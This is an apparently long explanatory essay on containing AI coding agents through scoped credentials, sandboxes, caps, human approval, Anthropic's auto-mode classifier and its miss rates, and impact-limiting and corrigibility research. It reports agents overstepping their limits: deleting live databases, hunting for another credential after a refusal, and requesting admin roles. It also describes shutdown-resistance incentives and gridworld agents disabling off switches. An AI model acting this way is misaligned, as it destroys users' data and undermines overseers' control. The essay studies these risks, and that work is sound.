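The most direct way to apply least privilege is to issue a credential for one task and let it expire when the task ends. The server that holds the data enforces this limit, so it works whatever command the agent uses. It stops errors that reach beyond the task's data, but not errors within that data. Its precision depends on how finely the service divides its permissions, which was a problem at Railway. The agent also shouldn't choose the permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how someone at the company asked Claude Code, its coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

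A list of allowed actions works in the harness, before a request reaches any server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a list of read-only tools, such as those for reading and searching files, that run without a check. In auto mode the agent can also edit files in the project folder without a check, because programmers can review and reverse those edits with version control. All other actions go to a further check.

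Lists can fail because a command's name may reveal little about its effects. The Prisma command that wiped the comparison website sounded like a harmless comparison. Users also write rules that are far too broad. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had added rules that allowed some commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

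Isolation puts the agent in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. In Claude Code, the agent can change files only in the folder where it is working, and can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks the destination. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, these limits also cover any program the agent starts, so it can't get round them by writing a script. The software company TrueFoundry cites internal testing in which the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

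A sandbox doesn't protect what's inside it. Anthropic warns that an agent can still damage code in a project folder it can write to and leak data over any connection it has. An agent could also send a destructive request to an approved server. The PocketOS agent caused its damage with a request to the hosting company, which a sandbox that allowed connections to that company would not have blocked. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because someone has to reconfigure them whenever the agent needs something new.

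Caps on amount, rate and spending can be set without knowing which actions are wrong. Suppose the shop lets an agent refund at most $50 per customer and 20 customers a day. However the agent misunderstands the refund policy, the shop loses at most $1,000 a day to the mistake. The cap on each refund limits the loss from each bad decision, and the daily cap limits how many bad decisions the agent can make before staff notice.

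Caps work best against repeated errors. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs running on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check caught the commands, but even if it had missed them, a cap of ten such operations an hour would have contained most of the damage. A cap on the number of actions doesn't help when a single action does all the harm, as at PocketOS. Caps can also stop legitimate work on an unusually busy day.

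### One mistaken command

The online shop could combine these limits in a short policy for the agent that cleans up test environments:

| What the agent may do | Condition | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit files | Only in the project folder | Operating system |
| Connect to the database server | No other connections | Network proxy |
| Delete a database | The developer approves, and at most one a day | Harness |
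| Change or delete data | Only in the test environment named in the task | Database server |
| Anything else | Refused | Harness |

Suppose the live database, shop-1, and the test database, shop-2, are on the same server. The agent again takes "the old test environment" to mean the older database, shop-1, and asks to delete it.

1. The harness finds a rule that allows the agent to delete databases, so it doesn't refuse outright. The name "shop-1" doesn't tell it that this one is live.
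2. The agent has deleted nothing else today, so the daily cap doesn't apply.
3. The harness asks the developer, "Delete shop-1?" She has already approved forty harmless commands this morning, and she approves this one.
4. The network proxy lets the request through, because it goes to the permitted server.
5. The database server finds that the agent's credential gives it no rights over shop-1, and returns an error.

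Only the last check compared the target with the task. A better approval message might also have helped, such as one showing the time of the database's latest order. If the developer had seen that a customer had bought something two minutes earlier, she would probably have stopped.

After a refusal, a helpful agent could look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, and it can read the project's settings file. The company therefore has to cancel the old credential that opened both databases as well as issue a new one. The policy also adds work in ordinary use, because the developer needs a new credential for each clean-up.

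### When people approve nearly everything

Approval gates are also an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. With agents, people often don't take that opportunity. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high rate isn't a failure in itself, but people may stop reading them.

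Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

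This is much worse than the 90% of wrongful requests that the reviewer caught in the earlier deletion calculation. At 13.6%, the gate's net result would fall from $183,960 to about $107,560, only slightly better than the $99,010 without a gate.

The testers may have been less careful than people are with their own work, since nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic also published the result while announcing an automatic alternative to manual approval, so it had a reason to stress manual approval's weaknesses. But users' behaviour suggests the problem is real. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point done this or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

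Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may be rejecting poor designs rather than dangerous ones, so this doesn't show that they would spot a harmful action, but it suggests that they read requests about things they have a view on. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions, which are rare, would interrupt users much less often, and each interruption would be more likely to matter.

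### Letting software approve

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model make most approval decisions. The model checks an action quickly, then either allows it or flags it and examines it more carefully. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system asks a person to step in.

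Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff's agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful check removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history.

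The 0.4% rate of needless blocks gives some idea of how much a tighter limit reduces an agent's usefulness. If these blocks occur at random, a job of 100 tool calls has a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). With the fast check alone, at least one would be almost certain. The 33% figure overstates how many jobs fail, since the agent usually finds another way after a block. But it doesn't count the time agents lose on detours, or the jobs a company never gives the agent because the policy rules them out.

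Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Careful reviewers might add more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Business users of auto mode also complete about 25% more code changes, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase.

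### Shielding

Auto mode estimates whether each action is safe. For some simpler systems, engineers can instead prove that a program will never break a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The method adds a safeguard called a *shield*.

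Building a shield takes four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in a formal language and translate it into an automaton. This is a finite set of states with fixed moves between them, in which breaking the rule leads to an error state.
2. They write a second automaton that describes, roughly, how the surroundings can behave.
3. They combine the two into a game between the program and its surroundings. A computer works out the *winning region*, the set of states from which the program can keep the rule for ever, even if its surroundings always make the worst possible move.
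4. While the program runs, the shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the game in the winning region. The shield can give the program a list of permitted actions to choose from, or wait for its choice and replace an unsafe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre a second flows out. To protect the valve from wear, the program must leave it in each new position for at least three seconds.

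The shield stops the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank still has room, but three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could fill it. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. Both limits come from working out in advance which situations the program might be unable to escape, and neither is written in the safety rule.

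The shield blocks an action only if, according to the model of the surroundings, that action could lead to a violation. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how the program learns or how well it performs. But the guarantee fails if the model is wrong, for example if a burst pipe lets in 3 litres a second, more than the model allows for.

The shop could use the same reasoning for a narrow rule, such as always having at least one copy of the order book. Suppose the live database's disk may fail at any time but the backup's disk never does. Deleting the backup wouldn't break the rule immediately, but a disk failure could then break it, so a shield would block the deletion. It would still let the agent delete the live database while the backup existed, so it would prevent permanent loss but not an outage.

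A shield for everything the coding agent does would need a model of every file, program, customer and colleague that its commands might affect, and nobody has such a model that is both complete and small enough to compute with. Nor can anyone write "don't delete what somebody needs" as a formal rule that covers every case. Research on shields still uses much simpler settings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates software that builds the model and the shield automatically, but its agents move around small grids, avoiding lava or an opponent.

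For language-model agents, researchers have settled for checking requests against rules rather than trying to predict every consequence. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites Progent and MiniScope, two systems from 2025 that control agents' permissions from outside the model. Li and Zhao favour a design in which a separate program compares each proposed action with what the user authorised, then permits the action, narrows it or asks a person.

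### Can training replace outside limits?

Developers could also try to train an agent to refuse dangerous requests. Li and Zhao argue that this can't work for actions as it does for text. A model can learn to recognise harmful text, such as instructions for a crime, because it is harmful whoever asked for it. But whether a command to delete a user's account is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, and the command doesn't contain that information. An action is acceptable only if the authority it uses lies within the authority the user granted. A test that records only whether the model refused can't detect an agent that finishes a harmless task using far more authority than it needed.

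Their evidence comes from three studies, all by their own research group. One found that models trained to resist malicious instructions often reacted to particular words instead of the danger. Another tested such models as agents and found that they failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. On one kind of attack that avoided the usual suspicious words, a trained model deleted an account 78% of the time, while the untrained model refused. These two studies concern hidden instructions from attackers. They show that badly aimed training can make an agent less useful and less safe, but they don't rule out that training could make an agent more careful about its own mistakes.

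The third study involved no attackers. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models requests about email, online shopping and files. Many requests had both a narrow solution and a broader one that needed fewer details. In the first test, the models chose one of 20 "skills", which are written instructions for a kind of job. They picked too broad a skill or gave no usable answer 36–53% of the time. In the second test, the models were given a skill and chose tools to carry it out. The equivalent failures occurred 45–67% of the time.

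Li and Zhao conclude that agents stay within the least privilege needed from start to finish on under 15% of requests. That figure is too harsh because it multiplies the rates of exactly correct answers in the two tests, so choosing too little authority also counts against the model. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided both overreach and empty answers in 64.5% of the skill tests and 52.6% of the tool tests, which multiply to about 34%. The test was also strict in counting any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as overreach, and the models were not instructed to prefer narrow options. Even so, overreach in nearly half of ordinary requests is a good reason not to leave broad permissions available.

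Failures reached 96% in tests where the skill's instructions explicitly stated what it permitted. This fits badly with the theory that models overreach because they can't see what the user authorised, since they should then do better when the instructions state it. So missing information can't be the whole explanation, and better training might help after all. For a company using today's agents, though, the result strengthens the case for limits set from outside the agent, because agents evidently don't keep to written ones.

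*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes the same gap for agents that share a system. Each agent has a written record of the resources assigned to it, but its technical permissions are wider. The danger is that an agent will change something that its permissions let it change but its assignment doesn't cover. Least privilege means narrowing each agent's permissions until they match its assignment.

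Outside limits can also restrict the agent's users, which aligning the agent with those users can't do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that an organisation may need such restrictions. If an employee isn't allowed to see colleagues' salaries, an agent that tries to do whatever the employee wants would try to look them up on request, so it needs a limit set from outside.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

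Official guidance on agents, such as the cyber security agencies' 2026 advice, favours the same limits. The US state of Utah has gone further by writing detailed terms for particular medical systems.

One of them, from Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to adults through an app. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the app starts at $4.99 a month. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can only select from treatment plans approved in advance, based on photographs of the face and a set of clinical facts. All the treatments go on the skin, and the system doesn't handle severe acne. This is denial by default. The system can't prescribe a dangerous pill by mistake because no pill is on the list. It could still choose the wrong cream or misdiagnose another skin condition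 as acne.

Doctors review the system's decisions less closely in stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews the decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The correction delay therefore grows as evidence accumulates, which is reasonable if the worst likely result is a rash that clears up when the patient stops using the cream. But the first stage is small, so even if none of the 100 patients had a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same statistical rule that applied to the agent's deletions.

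Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Utah requires a higher rate of agreement from another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the threshold rises to 99%. The state allows monthly sampling only after these two stages. The system must also pass a patient to a person if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

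Numerical conditions like these are better than a promise to relax review when things go well, but they aren't a strong test. Requiring more than 98% agreement across 250 cases allows at most four disagreements, and a system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing. The agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally, whether they concern a harmless preference or a dangerous drug interaction.

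The pilots have met opposition. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, and complained that the state had started it without consulting the board. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI's decisions generally matched those of doctors, though the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. Nolla did work with the state's medical board before its launch. But the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so it is unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

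## Can an agent be designed to limit its own effects?

Limits imposed from outside an agent depend on people to issue narrow credentials, cancel old ones, and notice that a harmless-sounding command can wipe a database. An agent that limited its own effects could help where nobody had thought to set a limit. Researchers have been trying to design such agents since at least 2014, and have mostly produced mathematics and experiments in tiny simulated worlds.

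### Agents that accept correction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI, set out the problem in a research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). One chapter is about error-tolerant agent designs. Soares and Fallenstein are most concerned with the programmers' errors. They expect early AI systems to have flawed goals, and they want people to be able to fix the flaws later. People can switch off ordinary software and change its code. But a capable enough agent would have a reason to resist this, because it can reach most goals more easily if it keeps running with its goals unchanged.

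Soares and Fallenstein want agents that reason "as if they are incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways" and so accept correction. They call such reasoning *corrigible*. They doubt that a penalty for deceiving the programmers would be enough, because the agent would still have a reason to resist correction and could look for behaviour that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest starting with a toy version, the *shutdown problem*. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a clean-up and nothing if someone switches it off first. It then gains by blocking the switch. If it instead earns 20 points for being switched off, it gains by pressing the switch itself. Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference* technique aims to remove both incentives by giving the agent, on shutdown, exactly what it could have expected to earn by carrying on. Soares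 and Fallenstein consider this only a partial solution. One gap is that an agent that is indifferent to shutdown also has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) goes further. It presents an agent that accepts correction in simulations of several toy universes, and proves that the agent would do the same in a broad range of others. The proof relies on an explicit reward function that the agent can leave untouched. No one can identify such a function in a language-model agent, so the result doesn't directly apply to one.

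Corrigibility also does little about a mistake that nobody has noticed. The shop's agent would have accepted a correction, but it deleted the database before anyone could offer one.

### Limited tasks, powers and effects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed several related ideas on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort. The alternative is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A task-directed AI can ask its user questions before and during a job, and it doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. Its designers also need to explain only what counts as doing the job safely, not everything people value. The drawback is that an obedient, powerful AI may tempt its users to misuse it.

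Today's agents mostly fit this description because they are given limited tasks. The shop's agent only had to delete one database and stop. But a limited task doesn't necessarily limit the damage if the agent can reach something valuable while doing it.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that an AI with a limited task may need only limited resources and abilities. But abilities are hard to limit because a general system doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so developers can't weaken one and leave the other alone. Similarly, a model that knows how to create a database will also know how to delete one.

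Under the *minimality principle*, the first very advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that does the job. Arbital's *Minimality principle* measures danger by the kind of thinking a plan requires, rather than by how risky its physical actions look. For example, an AI might normally search for solutions within one field, while searches across every field would be rare, visible to the programmers, and allowed only with their permission. A similar limit could be useful on a much smaller scale. The PocketOS staging job became dangerous when the agent went looking for a credential in an unrelated file, and a design that flagged the wider search would have given someone a chance to step in.

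A *low-impact* agent tries to avoid large side effects of any kind. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of an AI asked to paint all cars pink, which should not do this with self-replicating machines that keep spreading after they have painted the cars. The hope is that "have fewer side effects" is a simpler idea to teach than a list of bad effects, which would always be incomplete.

The obvious way to define impact is to compare what happens if the AI follows its plan with what happens if it does nothing:

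penalty = λ × expected distance between the two outcomes

Here λ (lambda) sets how much impact counts against the task. Arbital lists several ways in which this could go wrong:

- *Offsetting.* An AI that cures cancer might kill other people to keep the death rate where it would have been.
- *Chaos.* Almost any action eventually changes the weather everywhere. If every plan already gets the maximum penalty, the AI has no reason to avoid causing a hurricane.
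- *Stasis.* The AI might take control of the surroundings to stop them from drifting away from the "do nothing" outcome.
- *Backups.* If a second AI would do the job whenever the first one didn't, each can calculate that its own impact is close to zero.

The measure must also distinguish the consequences to allow from those to prevent. It is fine for people to notice that their cars are pink, but the painting machines must not spread. Both are consequences of the finished job, and the obvious difference is that people dislike only the second. If the measure has to include that judgement, it loses the simplicity that made low impact attractive. In that case, Arbital suggests the more modest use of ranking a plan's effects by size so that the operators can review the largest.

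### Penalising lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the idea into something they could test. At each step, their agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

r − β × d(c; b)

The current state of the world is c, and b is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The function d measures how far c deviates from b, and β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. A weighted penalty is more flexible than a ban because the reward for a task can outweigh it. An agent asked for an omelette can still break the eggs it needs, but it won't break a vase just to save a few steps.

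*Reachability*, R(x; y), measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability across all states:

d(c; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The sum covers every state s, and |S| is the number of states.

Suppose the shop's world has only four possible states: both databases exist, only the live one exists, only the test one exists, or neither exists. No one can restore a deleted database. The baseline is the state that would exist if the agent did nothing, which is the one with both databases.

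| Agent's action | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the baseline state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the test database | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deletes the live database | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deletes both | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column shows a cruder measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. Under this measure, an agent that has already deleted one database receives no further penalty for deleting a second, whereas relative reachability distinguishes one deletion from two.

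The measure doesn't distinguish the right deletion from the wrong one, however, because it counts every state equally. If the agent could restore the live database from a backup but not the test one, deleting the live database would carry no penalty, and the measure would favour the wrong deletion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, with the weights learned from human feedback. That would fix the example, but the agent would again depend on someone's judgment of what matters.

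### Preserving the ability to do other things

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a broader measure in 2019, *attainable utility preservation*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation:

d(c; b) = (1/|G|) × Σ |V(b) − V(c)|

G is the set of auxiliary goals. For each goal, V is the best score the agent could get from that state by pursuing it.

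Suppose the shop's agent has three auxiliary goals: filling orders, running software tests and writing reports. If it does nothing, it could score 10, 4 and 2 on them. Deleting the test database makes the scores 10, 0 and 2, so the penalty is 4/3, or about 1.3. Deleting the live database makes them 0, 4 and 2, so the penalty is 10/3, or about 3.3. If the task is worth 2 points and β is 1, it is worthwhile to delete the test database but not the live one.

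This works only if the agent knows which database holds the orders. An agent that believes shop-1 is the test database will calculate a penalty of 1.3 for deleting it and go ahead. The penalty can stop an agent that knows about a side effect but has no other reason to avoid it. The shop's agent didn't know which database held the orders, so the penalty wouldn't have stopped it.

The choice of auxiliary goals seems to matter less than one might expect. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour in small simulated worlds even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. This is probably because breaking something usually makes many goals harder to achieve at once.

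The formula also penalises *gains* in what the agent could achieve. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a world where the agent could disable its own off switch. When they compared the agent's state with what would have happened had it done nothing throughout, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making useful improvements.

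### What the gridworld experiments found

The experiments took place in *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by trial and error over 10,000 attempts and averaged the results of 20 training runs. They gave a score of 1 for the behaviour they wanted and 0 for the behaviour they had designed the gridworld to expose.

- *Sushi.* A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to its goal. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because a person eating it is an irreversible change. These agents scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.
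- *Vase.* The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. With "what if I had done nothing all along" as the baseline, several versions took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back, so that it broke as it would have anyway. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.
- *Box.* The shortest route to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner. Agents with no penalty, or with the cruder penalty for losing the baseline state, scored 0. Relative reachability and attainable utility brought the score close to 1.

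A badly chosen baseline made agents behave worse than they did with no penalty. The best general solution was to compare each action with doing nothing *at that step*, and to count delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps later. With this "stepwise" baseline, both measures did well in all three worlds.

The results are a proof of concept from small worlds built to reveal particular faults. The researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty in each world and kept the best, using a score for what the designers really wanted. Nobody has such a score for a real office job. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which the shop's agent certainly lacked.

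Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states. Forty files, each either present or deleted, have about a trillion possible states. Doing nothing is also not always a harmless baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a driver on a winding road who does nothing will crash, so a penalty that uses this baseline would not count coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. An agent halfway through moving a shop's records to a new server could likewise do damage by stopping.

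### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, which doesn't need a measure of impact. It picks at random from the higher-scoring actions a trusted source might take. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action is likely to exploit whatever the score left out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which presents the quantilizer as an error-tolerant framework, gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

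The designers start with a base distribution, which assigns a probability p(a) to each action a. It might describe how competent people do the job. The agent ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. As *when to use quantilization* explains, each remaining action gets the probability p(a)/q, and all others get zero.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the cost c(a) of an action is never negative, it follows that:

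expected cost = Σ over the top actions of (p(a)/q) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ over all actions of p(a) × c(a)

The final sum is the expected cost of the base distribution. Suppose competent administrators wrongly delete the live database in one clean-up out of 10,000, and each deletion costs $100,000. Their expected cost is $10 per clean-up.

| q | Chance of the wrong deletion | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
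| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | $10 |
| 0.1 | at most 1 in 1,000 | at most $100 |
| 0.01 | at most 1 in 100 | at most $1,000 |

An agent that simply maximised its score would have no built-in limit on its effects. If the score measured free disk space and the live database was the larger of two databases, the agent might delete the live one every time.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest possible expected score for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful, which is an advantage over impact penalties. But the bound is only as good as the base distribution, and a task that requires far better results than people achieve needs a small q, which weakens the guarantee.

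The bound also has to apply to whole plans. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.5 could be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the people it imitates to carry out a disastrous sequence. To limit that factor to 10, it would need a q of about 0.79 at every step, which leaves little room for improving on those people.

### From gridworlds to language models

A version of Taylor's idea is easy to try with language models. A developer can sample n plans from a model, have another program score them, and run the one with the highest score. The chosen plan can't do more harm than all n plans combined, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single plan. With ten samples, the bound is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. However, the base distribution is now the model's behaviour, including its tendency to guess what "old" means. If the model misreads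 the name in 5% of plans, the bound allows for a chance of up to 50% that the chosen plan misreads it.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to settings where nobody can calculate what an agent could achieve. It replaces those values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that set a safety margin from past errors. This is a better way to choose β than trying eight values and keeping the best one. It guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite number of decisions, but does not limit how bad each outcome is.

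The safeguards on working agents described earlier, such as permissions, sandboxes and Anthropic's auto mode, don't calculate an impact penalty. Current models also don't reliably keep their footprint small without being told to, as the FORTIS tests showed.

### Who decides what counts as a large effect?

Any measure of impact also faces Wei Dai's objection that someone very unsure of their values can't say which actions are high-impact. Even reversibility depends on values, because nobody can reverse every consequence of an action. If an agent deletes a database and someone restores it, a customer may still be annoyed and the log will still have extra entries. When people call the deletion reversible, they mean they can undo the effects they care about.

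Dai gave the extreme example of someone who believes that only preventing suffering matters, and who might conclude that all their resources should go towards stopping space colonisation. For that person, spending money on anything else is an irreversible, high-impact choice.

Rohin Shah replied that the agent wouldn't need a perfect definition if it could predict which actions a person would find crazy and get approval for those, much as employees usually know what to check with their manager. Dai answered that people's judgement is reliable only in familiar situations. A much more capable AI would have to break a strange question into smaller ones that a person could answer safely, which is also a hard problem. Shah suggested gradually expanding what the AI does, with people approving impactful actions only after long deliberation.

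For the work companies give agents now, Shah's first reply seems good enough. The shop's owner is not deeply uncertain whether the order book matters. Dai's objection is stronger for an AI whose actions could change society in ways people have never had to judge.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AGI. Yudkowsky thought an AI could learn to avoid unnecessary effects, and to report the large ones for checking, much more easily than it could learn everything people value. In his example, an AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

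Christiano doubted that low impact was the easier target. He expected that an AI that predicted its user's instructions, and only occasionally asked for real ones, would make mostly harmless errors. An AI doesn't need a subtle model of human values to predict that users won't order their own deaths. He also thought a trained classifier could identify most of the instructions that a person would strongly object to. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful search for plans might find one that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill them.

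### Knowing when to ask

A commenter called zhukeepa raised a similar worry with Christiano, arguing that an agent that accepts correction is safe only if it recognises when it should consult someone. Zhukeepa called an agent *high-impact calibrated* if, whenever its user would consider an action high-impact, the agent classifies it that way with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε.

Even with a small ε, an agent can miss some high-impact actions. If these actions are as common as the irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample, about 80 of every 10,000 calls would be high-impact. With an ε of 1%, the agent could miss nearly one of those 80 on average.

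Zhukeepa argued that calibration would be hard to achieve because much of what people know about their own work is tacit. A company founder may choose a successor who has more business experience but doesn't share the founder's sense of what makes the company work, and the result can be disastrous. Zhukeepa thought an agent could recognise high-impact decisions in new situations only if it represented the world much as its user does. Zhukeepa then asked whether Christiano expected the agent to learn those representations or to have an action space so limited that no plausible mistake could be catastrophic.

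Christiano rejected the premise that the agent had to think like its user, arguing that it could generalise well in other ways and that most high-impact decisions are easy to spot from simple facts about irreversibility and the use of resources. An agent needs little philosophical skill to notice that a contract binding all its future behaviour is important, even if it can't tell whether the contract is good. Christiano suspected that zhukeepa was imagining an AI that was brilliant in some ways and implausibly dumb in others. An AI that failed to notice the important decision would have made a mistake, but it would still be corrigible in Christiano's sense. Christiano expected such subtle mistakes to be catastrophic only rarely. Dai wasn't persuaded that such uneven ability was implausible, since a training method might work much better in some areas than in others.

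The accidents with deployed agents give some support to both sides. The agents at Replit and PocketOS didn't need tacit knowledge to recognise that deletion is serious. If they had asked before *every* deletion, whatever they believed about the target, they would have consulted a person in time. The accident with the comparison website supports zhukeepa better, because "migrate diff" looked like a harmless comparison and gave the agent little reason to ask.

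A small action space makes this kind of recognition less important. Zhukeepa accepted that an agent doesn't need to generalise like a human to do many narrow tasks safely, such as playing Go, proving theorems and probably much engineering work. When a programmer uses an AI to build a web app and the AI can't reach the live database, the worst case is usually that the programmer has to go back to an earlier version. Somebody still has to judge what matters when setting that limit, so Dai's point about values still applies, but now a person who knows the business makes that judgement.

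### Rejecting actions instead of perfecting outcomes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an agent's motives can tolerate more error if they concern its actions rather than the long-run future. He is responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI with strange, inhuman motives will cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that current training methods may well produce strange motives, and that an AI which optimised the whole future extremely hard for slightly wrong values would produce a world of little worth to people. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that its motives don't have to be exactly right for this.

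The most important motives for such an AI are those that make it reject dangerous options. These motives can work like a person's rule against lying. The person rules out any statement that would be a lie, then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds. They may refuse to lie now even if that leads them to tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

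Carlsmith compares this to sorting pictures of cats. A program can have an odd concept of a cat and still sort nearly all real photographs correctly. The oddness matters much more if the program has to create the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an AI might have learned a concept close to honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The difference does no harm as long as the two concepts agree in the situations the AI actually meets.

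An example with invented numbers shows why this might be so. Suppose a concept misclassifies one action in 1,000. If it is used to filter actions that come up for unrelated reasons, it will be wrong about once in 1,000 times. But an optimiser that searches a million actions for the highest score will find about 1,000 misclassified ones, and if some of those score highest because of the error, it will choose one of them. Quantilization limits this effect by searching less hard.

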